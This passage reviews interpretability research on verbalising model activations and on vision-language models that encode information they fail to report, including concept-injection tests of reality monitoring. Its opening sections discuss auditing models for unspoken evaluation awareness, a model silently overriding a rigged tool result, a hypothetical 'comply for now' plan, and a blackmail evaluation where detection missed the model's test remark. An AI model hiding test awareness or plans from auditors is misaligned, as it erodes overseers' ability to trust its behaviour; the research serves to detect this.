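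In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out before using the tool, and a separate method that traces how internal features influence an output supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Even with the tracing, these references needed interpreting. The researchers took them to mean that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

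Descriptions are hardest to corroborate when they concern whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions and, in ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced a suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, and steering the model toward or away from awareness of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation would pass the same checks if it encoded only artificial prompts or exam-style formatting.

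### Whether different verbalisers agree

Different methods that read the same fact from a model's activations should agree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported NLA descriptions, although the features represent broader concepts than the descriptions mention. Other comparisons have found less agreement.

Bai (2026), in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, compared self-reports, activation oracles and an NLA on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On three sets of test prompts, the model often said, when asked, that it was probably being evaluated, while the oracle and the NLA indicated this less than 5% of the time. The oracle once justified its answer by citing the mention of a specific layer, which was in the oracle's own prompt but not in the target model's. Released oracles with broader training did not make this mistake,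 but whether they detected more than self-reports depended on the model.

In a second test, the model wrote short stories, and Bai collected predictions about each story from the NLA's descriptions of the prompt. Of the predictions that went beyond the prompt, 60.8% fitted the story. When the researchers turned the NLA's predictions into questions, self-reports matched the story 44.3% of the time, and an untrained oracle's answers matched it 20.1% of the time. The NLA's descriptions did not answer more than 95% of the original benchmark questions.

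Disagreement of this kind doesn't show which method is wrong, since the methods may describe different parts of the same computation. Agreement would also be weaker evidence than it looks, because the verbalisers often start as copies of the same model and may make similar guesses.

### What an auditor may infer

If the description of an activation reads "safety test; the model is suspicious and plans to comply for now", the auditor may take this as some evidence that the activation contains information about tests. The evidence is stronger if descriptions at nearby positions repeat the theme, and more informative if nothing in the transcript suggests a test. A specific detail, such as the name of a benchmark, deserves less trust unless the auditor can confirm it.

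The plan to comply is only a hypothesis. Šekrst and Geld propose that reports list such claims separately, along with the error rate for claims that can be checked, which they treat as the minimum error rate for the rest. To test each claim, they suggest editing the clause about the plan and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructions hardly differ, the reconstruction score gives the clause no support. If they do differ, the auditor can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. When the supposed cause is in the prompt, editing the prompt and running the model again is simpler, as with `randomNum`.

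Šekrst and Geld argue that auditors lack independent checks where they most need them, for instance when a model may be deceiving them. This is true of checks against a known answer, but an auditor who cannot confirm that a model has a suspected plan can still test whether the model behaves as that plan would lead it to.

An auditor can infer very little from a description that mentions nothing suspicious. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, and in some transcripts it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The NLA flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's words did. The responses were long, so most of the 50 sampled tokens were not near the model's remark about being tested, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not mention it.

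## What vision-language models encode but do not say

A verbaliser's description of a text is hard to distinguish from a good guess based on the same text. With images, researchers can instead ask a vision-language model a question, look for the answer in its activations, and check whether it matches the model's reply. If the activations contain the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, it has encoded information that it failed to express. This method requires a way to interpret visual tokens, which, unlike text tokens, do not correspond to pieces of text.

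### Reading words from image patches

The logit lens works on any activation, including those at visual tokens. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, used it to look for parts of animals and people, such as a cat's tail, in LLaVA and related open models. They took 567 photographs in which annotators had outlined the parts, and checked how high the right word ranked at the patches inside each outline. They converted the rank to a score,

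score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

so that first place gives 1 and last place gives 0, and kept the best patch for each part. The average was about 0.8 or higher in the three main models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 0.8 means roughly eighth place. The right words already ranked fairly high at the language model's first layer.

A patch of fur could belong to many things, so some component has to combine it with information from the rest of the cat. To find out which, the researchers blocked attention between each part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference, which suggests that the vision encoder had already combined most of this information. Blocking it in both components lowered the scores a lot. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the language model made up for most of the loss, so it can build visual representations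 as well as use the encoder's.

The share of visual tokens that researchers can interpret as words depends on what they compare the tokens with. When Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with the vocabulary's vectors, they could interpret 34–62% of them in models based on OLMo, but fewer than 20% in models based on Qwen2. Their method, LatentLens, instead compares each visual token with the language model's activations for words in sentences. It gave consistently higher shares at all layers, so visual tokens seem to resemble words in context more than isolated vocabulary entries. This was true even with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text.

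### Heads that read text and name objects

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each computing its own attention weights and copying different information. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, looked for the heads that read printed text. They placed random English words on photographs, asked models to transcribe them, and used the logit lens to find the heads whose outputs most favoured the right word. When they replaced the output of each head in the top 10% with that head's average output, none of the four models they studied could still transcribe the words.

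These heads help the model name things in an image as well as read text. Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers" when Feucht and colleagues forced the heads to attend to a bird's wing, and "branch" when they forced them to attend to a branch. The researchers therefore call them verbalisation heads.

Apart from its attention weights, a head applies a fixed table of numbers to whatever it attends to. Adding up the tables of all the verbalisation heads gives one table L, which can be applied to an activation h from any layer:

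scores = W · norm(L · h)

This has the same form as the J-lens, but L comes directly from the heads' weights. The verbalisation lens gives sensible words from the first layer of the language model, where the logit lens mostly gives noise. It also almost perfectly distinguishes images that contain an object from images that don't. It is much worse at finding the object's outline. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.19 for Qwen3-VL-8B, against 0.16 for the logit lens. One possible reason for the low overlap is that models store general information about an image at unrelated patches.

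To check that the model uses what the lens reads, the researchers inverted the table to get a direction for a word, then swapped one object for another at every visual token:

new activation = old activation − λ · v(ant) + α · λ · v(iPod)

Here λ is the amount of the ant direction already in the activation, so patches without an ant barely change. With α set to 4, Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a plant stem, with a glossy, reddish-brown finish. The edit changed the object in the description but kept the ant's colour and shine, which is good evidence that the model uses these directions to identify objects. However, edits worked best when α was well above 1, perhaps because some information about the ant lay outside its direction.

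### Encoders that do better than the whole model

A vision-language model's answers may not reflect information that a lens can find inside the model. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with their own vision encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between two images. A vision encoder can't answer questions in words, so the researchers derived its answers directly from its vectors. The complete models did far worse than these readouts, and often little better than chance.

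The project page of *Hidden in plain sight* summarises tests of three explanations. Readouts of visual information remained effective throughout the model, which is evidence against the information fading on its way through. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little, so misunderstanding of the prompt seems to explain little of the problem. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector, which supports the third explanation, that the language model makes poor use of the information.

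The language model may even improve visual information before failing to use it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested how well visual tokens support segmentation, the task of dividing an image into its objects. Performance rose gradually over the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also compared models' final answers with probe results at the encoder, the projector and the language model's output.

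### Things with and without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the gap arises because a vision-language model compares two things by naming them and comparing the names, so it does badly when it has no names for them.

In their main task, the researchers show the model two images. The first has a point labelled "REF", and the second has four labelled points, one of which matches it. If REF is on the pedal of a bicycle, the right answer is the point on the other bicycle's pedal. The researchers sorted 23,154 such questions by whether the reference point was on a part with a well-known name, such as a pedal, or on a part without one, such as the place where the handlebars meet the stem.

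The models either answered immediately or reasoned in writing first. For the internal readout, the researchers took the visual tokens in a small square around each point and chose the option whose activations were most similar to those at REF. They report the layer where this worked best.

They repeated the test with ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, and with "squiggles", closed curves drawn through random points. Another version used faces of celebrities the models recognised and faces of people who don't exist. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

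| Model and material | Immediate answer | After written reasoning | Internal readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, named points | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unnamed points | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
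| Qwen3-VL-2B, common shapes | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the readout beat the better of the two verbal answers by 3.3 percentage points on named points and 13.7 on unnamed ones. The gap was largest for squiggles. InternVL3.5-2B, the smallest model in another family, instead had a larger gap for named points than for unnamed ones. However, its immediate answers were close to chance on both kinds.

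The models' written reasoning shows how names help. Given a reference point on an aircraft, Qwen3-VL-2B identified it as the nose cone and then looked for the nose cone in the second image. For squiggles, models made up descriptions that didn't fit, and Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by 19.4 points. But reasoning doesn't always help, even when the model has a name to use. Qwen3-VL-2B's score on celebrities fell from 77.1% before reasoning to 59.2% after it.

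The logit lens gave similar results. At a patch showing a star, the top word in Gemma 3 12B was unrelated to the image for about 30 layers, then became "triangle" or "pointed", then "star", and finally "five", presumably because the star has five points. At one squiggle patch, the top word was "legs".

### Teaching names and teaching comparison

If missing names cause the errors, giving the squiggles names should help. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to name each squiggle on single-image tasks, so the models never practised matching between images. The names were ordinary nouns such as "anchor", human names such as "John", or random strings such as "0QK2Z2".

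All three kinds of name improved accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with nouns, 70.2% with human names and 62.8% with random strings. Gemma 3 4B's rose from 30.5% to 65.1% with random strings, its best result, but only to 50.5% with nouns. So even a previously meaningless string could serve as a name. After training, Qwen would generate reasoning that REF was a brick and D was a brick, so the answer was D.

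Fine-tuning on the matching task itself worked better. After training on 1,000 pairs of images, both models scored 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity. The models had no names for these shapes before training, but they could have developed names during it that also fit the new squiggles. The researchers therefore tested them on small mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. Gemma scored 99.3% on mazes with a five-by-five grid, and Qwen scored 90.5%. Both models' scores also rose by 6 to 16 points on matching faces and matching locations on real objects.

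The logit lens suggests that this training taught Qwen another way to do the task. The words the lens decoded at different squiggles overlapped more than they did after Qwen had learned nouns for the squiggles, even though Qwen was now more accurate. So a vision-language model can learn to compare shapes without first turning them into words, though standard training doesn't seem to require it.

A model can also recognise something in an image and still fail to use what it knows about that subject. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that models were about half as good at recalling facts when an image showed the subject as when the text named it. Probes on the models' internal states identified unreliable answers with over 92% accuracy, so those states also contained information about the failure.

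### Whether names explain the gap

The readout in *VLMs Need Words* has an advantage over the model because the researchers supply it with the locations of the five points, which the model has to find itself. The comparison in *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) is fairer, since its probe reads only the activation at the position where the model starts its answer.

On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of questions correctly in this version of the test. The new probe got 64%, and the readout that knew the locations got 100%. But the matching shapes were exact copies, and the readout that knew the locations did almost as well on the vision encoder's output, before the language model had processed it. Its high score was therefore mostly due to identical pixels producing similar vectors. Much of the gap reported for squiggles comes from information about the image that the model never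 turned into an answer.

The fairer gap was about the same for squiggles and common shapes, differing by 1.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Names raised answer accuracy and probe accuracy by similar amounts. So names help the model work out the match, but they don't explain why it fails to report a match it has worked out. For common shapes, the model could name the reference shape and find the label of a named shape. Combining these two steps would have given it about 82% accuracy, but its accuracy was 63%.

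For points on real objects, by contrast, the probe at the answer position did no better than the model itself (43.3% against 43.8%), while a readout given the locations scored 16 percentage points higher than the probe. The information was present at the visual tokens but did not reach the answer position. Zhaoning Zhang traces the comparison of shapes to 32 attention heads that connect the second image to the first. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image lowered accuracy on squiggles by 17 percentage points but hardly affected accuracy on real objects.

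Training only these heads on 2,000 examples raised accuracy on real objects from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the gain came from training on the task. The improvement is therefore not strong evidence that the problem lies in these particular heads.

### How many errors involve unused evidence

People more often ask models what is in a picture than give them matching tasks. *Encoded but Unused* examines models' wrong answers to questions about an object's colour, material or shape, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" The researchers tested two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 6,000 photographs.

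Their probe, VELens, is based on the logit lens. If the traffic light is red, VELens takes the visual tokens that cover it and calculates what share of the other colour words rank below "red". A small classifier combines the results from all layers. A second probe checks whether the model represents the traffic light itself. If both probes succeed but the model answered wrongly, the researchers count the evidence as present but unused. By this measure, unused evidence accounts for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

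Since the probe makes mistakes, they also calculated lower bounds. Let m be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and n the same share after they add visual noise to the object. Then

share with unused evidence ≥ 1 − m / n

Suppose a fraction q of errors truly lack the evidence. The researchers assume that the probe finds nothing in at least a share n of those cases, because it should do no better with no evidence than with noisy evidence. The share of all errors in which the probe finds nothing, m, is therefore at least q · n, so q is at most m / n. If m were 15% and n were 60%, at most a quarter of the errors would lack the evidence and at least three quarters would involve unused evidence. The actual lower bounds on the share of errors involving unused evidence were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

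The bounds depend on that assumption. A probe might choose "yellow" because the object is a banana, even if the model has encoded nothing about this banana's colour. If this happened often, the probe's results would overstate what the model encodes, and the bounds would be too high.

A further experiment gives some independent support. When the researchers increased the attention from text tokens to the object, they corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence, compared with 12% of the others. However, about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) also improved the accuracy of four model families without training them, by masking parts of the image so that the relevant regions stood out.

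### What a successful probe proves

As with text, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe learns from labelled examples which pattern to look for, but the model's later layers have had no such training.

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tested three open models on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. In 68–91% of errors, the logit lens ranked the right answer first at some middle layer. Zhang then copied activations from correctly answered cases into the failed ones. This almost never corrected the answer (none of 50 cases for LLaVA, none of 44 for Qwen, and at most one of 50 for InternVL at any layer and position). Zhang concludes that the signal in the middle layers doesn't cause the answer.

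Both halves of this argument have problems. The middle layers favoured "yes" in 95–100% of cases where the models wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where they wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that leaned towards "yes" for every picture would give the same figures without encoding the right answer. The copying test required the two cases to have different right answers, so when the model had wrongly answered "no", the copied activation came from a picture for which "no" was correct. There was little reason to expect that activation to change the answer to "yes".

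*Seen but Unsaid* gives stronger evidence for the same objection. Zhaoning Zhang removed the pattern that the probe used at the answer position, or made it two or four times as strong, and the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The probe could decode the right match from that pattern, but the model's answer didn't depend on it. Replacing both images with grey brought the probe's accuracy close to chance, so the probe was not relying only on cues in the question. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) uses similar controls for probes of spatial relations.

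*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that a vision-language model's activations encode the true number of objects and the number in its answer along substantially different directions. Strengthening the direction for the true count made the answers more accurate, while random directions made them worse. So the model could use its information about the true count, at least when that direction was strengthened.

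A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested the vision encoders of newer models, including Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. It cautions that when a probe recovers little information, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't detect.

### Dots that move left or right

Training the model is a more direct way to test whether it can use the information a probe finds. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) did this with images of red and blue dots. The red dots form the same pattern as the blue ones, but shifted, rotated or resized, and the model has to answer questions such as which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. The images contain no familiar objects, so the model can't guess the answer from where such objects usually appear.

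Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 47–52%, about chance, but probes at the position where the answer starts told left from right 80–86% of the time. The models also understood the question, at least in the simplest version. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on whether the two sets of dots were aligned rose from 47% to 89% when it received the dots' coordinates as text.

The researchers then fine-tuned parts of each model on 1,000 examples. Training only the early and middle layers of the language model gave about as much improvement as training all of it, and raised three of the four models to 82–86%. Training only the last layers gave at most 17% of the improvement. Before training, a probe could read the information, but it was not in a form the last layers could use. Once earlier layers supplied it in a usable form, the last layers could apparently produce the right answer.

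The training had narrow effects, however. A Qwen model trained on 1,000 rotation questions still answered them at chance. Probes of the vision encoders also did worst on rotation, at 57–78%, compared with 97–100% for shifts and changes of size. Some of the failures on rotation may therefore begin in the encoder.

### The gap in stronger models

Most of these studies use open models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and larger models don't always do better. In the Qwen3-VL family, the gap between readouts and verbal answers on real objects narrowed as models grew from 2 to 8 billion weights, mainly because the answers improved. Zhaoning Zhang found that the gap for shapes, on the fairer measure, shrank between 8 and 32 billion weights. But on the dots, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights averaged 54.7%, only slightly more than a smaller one's 51.1%.

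Gazak and colleagues found that the then-leading commercial models did much better at the dots than the small open models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.6%, GPT-5.4 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 77.2%. People with no training scored 84–94% on seven of the eight kinds of question. The near-total failure of the small open models therefore does not reflect a general limit of vision-language models.

Some of the gap remained, though. Opus 4.6 identified the direction of rotation correctly only 54% of the time. When it described the image before answering, its descriptions mentioned the right direction in 98% of cases, but its final answers contradicted those descriptions on 56% of rotation questions, compared with 4% of questions about shifts. A description can mention a direction without asserting it, but the errors here seem to have arisen after the model had described the rotation correctly.

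Researchers outside the companies can't probe these models' activations, but they can compare answers to the same question given as an image and as text. Opus 4.6 correctly judged whether dots on a line were aligned 76% of the time from the image and 100% of the time from the coordinates. The model could evidently do the reasoning, but researchers can't tell from this comparison whether the vision encoder failed to capture the dots' positions or the model's activations contained them and it still answered wrongly.

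## Whether a vision-language model can tell what it sees from what it is thinking of

A vision-language model can fail to report something in the image even though its activations contain it. It can also make the opposite error, reporting something that is active inside the model but did not come from the image as an object in the picture. Psychologists call the ability to tell perceived content from internally generated content "reality monitoring". Some use this term only for memories and use "reality testing" for the present moment, as *The Generative Adversarial Brain* explains, but studies of AI models use "reality monitoring" for both.

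A model can be said to "see" a dog when its representation of a dog comes from the image, and to "think of" a dog when the representation has some other cause, such as concept injection. If researchers inject "dog" and the model outputs "I see a dog", it has identified the injected concept but wrongly attributed it to the image.

### How people make the same mistake

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, trace people's difficulty in telling perception from imagination to the brain's use of the same systems for both. Someone can imagine turning a couch to work out whether it will fit through a door, but this helps only if the simulation draws on what they have learned from seeing real objects move. A separate copy of the visual system for imagination would prevent confusion but would be very wasteful. With one shared system, the brain needs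 some other way to tell whether its activity reflects reality.

People seem to distinguish what they see from what they imagine partly by the strength of the signal. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, had people imagine a striped pattern while they looked at flickering noise. On the last trial, without warning, a faint real pattern appeared in the noise. When its stripes ran in the imagined direction, 41% of people judged that they had seen something real, compared with 25% when the stripes were perpendicular. The researchers propose that the imagined and perceived signals add up, and that people judge the sum to be real if it crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 10, for example, and the faint pattern contributes 6 and imagining it contributes 5, people would judge the total of 11 to be real, although neither signal would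 be enough alone.

Strength can't be the only cue, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects without believing in them. *Imagery* adds that people can often summon a mental image and move it around just by thinking, which they can't do with real things.

### Keeping track of where a word came from

Language models also make mistakes about where text came from. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models pairs of words in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. The models recognised all of their own words when asked about the source immediately. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they recognised 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's. They apparently tended to attribute words to the user, whatever the source.

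Some vision-language models can reliably tell what is in an image from what is in a caption. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) paired photographs with captions that didn't match and asked 11 models what was in either the image or the caption. The best models almost always reported from the right source. When asked about the image, they mostly still did so even after the researchers swapped the markers that label the image and the caption, probably because the vectors for image patches and for words are very different. A simple probe separated the two kinds of vectors perfectly before the language model's first layer.

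Nothing marks an injected concept as injected, and it enters activations that already combine information from the image and the text. Earlier experiments showed that text-only models confuse injections with odd prompts. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a model that makes this mistake may have access to its internal state but be confused about where that state came from. Researchers can use images to test separately whether a model has access to the state and whether it can identify the source.

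### Injecting one concept while showing another

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) varied the image and the injected concept independently. On each trial, they gave the model an image and told it in the prompt that they might inject a "thought", which would be separate from the image. The model had to name the main object it saw, say whether there was an injected thought, and give one word for that thought. If the image showed a laptop and the researchers injected "airplane", the right answers were "laptop", "yes" and "airplane".

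The researchers made concept directions by Lindsey's subtraction method, but these grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41 of Gemma-3-27B. Adding a fixed multiple of them would therefore inject the concept far more strongly in late layers than in early ones. To compare layers, the researchers scaled each added vector to a fixed fraction, α, of the length of the activation it changed. They injected only from the start of the model's reply, after the model had processed the image and the question.

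A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injection, named the concept as the thought and did not also report seeing it. With a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B succeeded in 34.7% of trials over 150 concepts. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection, and it never reported an injection when random directions of the same relative size were injected.

To find out how often steering alone would produce the word, the researchers made the same injection but asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning thoughts. The exact word appeared in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% in the main test. The 34.7% figure for the main test comes from a looser measure that also accepts some associations, such as "loyalty" for a dog. On that measure, steering alone reached 15.3%. The gap persists on concepts that the researchers had not used to choose the layer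 and strength.

Injection also never changed Gemma's answer to yes on 100 factual questions whose answer was no. As discussed earlier, this control is weak because a push towards yes is hard to detect when a model strongly favours "no". But such a push would not lead Gemma to name the right concept. Gemma reported an injection in 44.7% of trials, and in about three quarters of these it also named the right concept and kept it out of the "seen" answer. The injection was still running while Gemma wrote the name, so steering may have contributed more to the name than the "first word" test suggests.

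### When a thought becomes a sight

As the injection got stronger, Gemma's answers more often listed the concept as a visible object. When the input image was only grey, they did so in none of the trials at α = 0.1, 22.7% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. This resembles the human reality threshold, but the similarity may be superficial, because the "seen" answer comes first and a stronger injection makes the model more likely to write the concept's name at the first opportunity.

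Showing an unrelated object reduced successful reports from 34.7% to 2.7%. The model usually still named the visible object correctly, but it reported an injection in only 15.3% of trials. Photographs and generated images had similar effects. Injecting at layer 33 instead of 37 gave a weaker result with a grey image, but showing an object did not weaken it further, and the model gave all three right answers in about 9% of trials.

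To find out at which layers the image interferes, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the image's activations with those of the grey image from a chosen layer onward. Replacing them from layer 15 restored the success rate to 33.3%. Replacing them from layer 25 or later did not help, and the model answered that it saw the injected concept in 69–77% of trials. This may be because the model's activations already encoded by layer 25 that the picture contained an object, and the injection determined which object the model named.

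In another test, the researchers wrote a wrong answer into Gemma's reply and asked whether the model had intended it. Lindsey could make Claude accept such an answer by injecting the concept beforehand. Gemma accepted the wrong answer in at most 1.3% of trials, probably because it could compare the answer with the picture.

### The effect of the wording

Small changes to the prompt changed which answer included the same concept. Without the sentence stating that thoughts are separate from the image, Gemma's success rate fell to 10.0%, and it reported seeing the concept in 65% of trials. When the question about injection came before the question about the visible object, the success rate was zero.

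In that last case, the model still had the concept available. The researchers compared activations from trials in which Gemma leaned towards "yes" with those from trials in which it leaned towards "no", and added the difference at layer 45. The model then named the right concept as a thought in 38.7% of trials. Under an introduction adapted from Lindsey's, which had also produced no successes, the same addition raised "yes" answers to 39% but successes to only 2.7%, and the concept mostly still appeared in the "seen" answer. So a missing report can mean that the model withholds the concept or attributes it to the image.

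Another rewording of the prompt made Gemma report injected thoughts on 93% of ordinary images of single objects, although nothing had been injected. It gave "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. These reports were false, because the prompt asked whether someone had inserted a concept into the model's activations, but the words are plausible associations that the model may well have represented.

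### The other five models

None of the other models for which the researchers could make the comparison named injected concepts more often when asked about thoughts than under steering alone. The table gives results with a grey image, and its two naming columns count only the exact word.

| Model | Reports an injection | Names the concept as a thought | Names it under steering alone | Reports seeing it |
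|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | Did not follow the prompt | 48.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B detected injections more often than Gemma did, with no false alarms, but it almost never identified the injected concept. InternVL3.5-8B reported an injection for all 150 ordinary images of objects, though nothing had been injected. LLaVA named the concept as a thought more often when a real object was in view (16.0% against 6.7% on the looser measure). This may be because LLaVA named the real object as what it saw, which left the injected word for the answer about what it was thinking of.

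### Putting the concept into the image's own activations

Researchers can also inject a concept at the visual tokens. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), adding a direction for another colour changed the colour that models reported for objects in photographs. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added directions for objects, which they computed from images. When they did this at layer 21 with a grey image, Gemma reported seeing the object in 47–49% of trials and an injected thought in at most 2%.

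It is debatable whether this is a failure of reality monitoring. If the injection changes the visual tokens as a real dog would, the model may have no way to tell the injection from a real dog. Injecting random directions at the same positions did make Gemma report an injection in up to 46% of trials, so it can detect some disturbances there. But these random injections were four times as strong as the concept injections.

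The same intervention also affected ordinary captions, when the prompt did not mention thoughts. The researchers took 108 photographs, injected an object that was absent from each, and asked for a one-sentence description. The absent object appeared in 87% of captions, and in none without injection. One caption described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. Injecting during the reply instead put the object into 5% of captions at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4.

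Answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a pizza in the image?" changed much less. The rate of wrong "yes" answers rose from 7% of photographs without injection to 12–19% with it, and unrelated or random directions had similar effects. A test for hallucinated objects that relies on such questions could therefore miss most of the problem.

### Seeing pictures that aren't there

Concept injection puts a model in a state that ordinary processing might never produce, so these percentages don't measure how often a model in normal use mistakes something it is thinking of for something it sees. Lindsey makes the same reservation about the text experiments. A more natural method is to ask the model to imagine something. When Gemma wrote a fixed sentence about a photograph, instructions to imagine another object strengthened the direction representing that object more than instructions not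 to think about it, for 95–99% of concepts in later layers. The researchers did not test whether the model would then claim to see the imagined object.

Models can describe absent images without any intervention. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Telling a model that there was no image and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on benchmark questions. The researchers take this as a sign that a model works in a different mode when it isn't told the image is missing.

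Such answers may not all involve an internal picture. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes* that models represent false visual content in some cases, and in others answer from clues in the question and only word the answer as a description. Only in the first case would a model be mistaking what it is thinking of for what it sees. The researchers could use probes to predict from activations which answers were likely to be mirages, but they leave the causal test of the two kinds to later work.

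Ordinary training does little to prevent either kind. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show that a model that ignores images pays a penalty of only

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If 90% of bananas in the training data are yellow, the rest are green, and the image always settles the matter, ignoring it costs about 0.47 bits per question, against 1 bit if the colours were equally common. Training also contains no missing images, so nothing teaches the model to point one out. The researchers added examples with blank and wrong images for which the right response was to decline. Across ten models, the rate of unsupported answers on such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models also sometimes declined when the image was fine, in up to a quarter of cases for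 one version.

### Whether the question changes what the model sees

If asking a model about its state alters that state, its answer may be true only of the altered state. A question can change the visual tokens only if it comes before the image, and the image usually comes first. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues put every prompt after the image, so the large effects of the prompts' wording must have arisen where the model processed the prompt and wrote its reply.

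Text that comes before the image changes the visual tokens. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* tests how well these tokens separate the parts of night-time highway photographs. A correct prefix about the scene raised the score, a measure of overlap, from 63.4 to 68.2, while a wrong prefix lowered it to 62.1. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave two models questions about coloured shapes, followed by the picture. In the middle and late layers, a probe could detect from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. When a description of the objects replaced the question, the probe stayed at chance.

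They then extracted a direction for "this is the object in question". When the model was shown one green shape and asked how many green shapes there were, adding this direction to its representation of a blue cross could change its answer from 1 to 2. This kind of intervention worked in about 60% of counting trials and nearly always on the other tasks. The direction also worked on photographs.

Questions also strengthened particular features. The instruction "Focus on the shape of each object" mostly strengthened the shape directions, and the equivalent instruction about colour mostly strengthened the colour directions. When the researchers froze the relevant object's tokens in late layers, the model became less confident of the right answer. But freezing stops every later change to those tokens, so preventing the strengthening may not be the only reason confidence fell.

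A small exploratory test of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the J-lens illustrates both the recoding and its limits. Before each image, a question asked whether the picture contained a particular object, such as a lamp, that was in fact absent. LLaVA said yes for all 39 images. At the visual tokens, the median rank among 32,000 words was 16 for objects in the image, 111 for the absent object named in the question, and 430 for absent objects the question did not mention. Naming an absent object thus seems to have made it more readable in the image's activations, though still much less readable than an object that was present. LLaVA also said yes whenever the object was present, so its answers probably reflected a general tendency to say yes. When asked to choose between the absent object and the present one, it was right in at least 75 of 78 trials.

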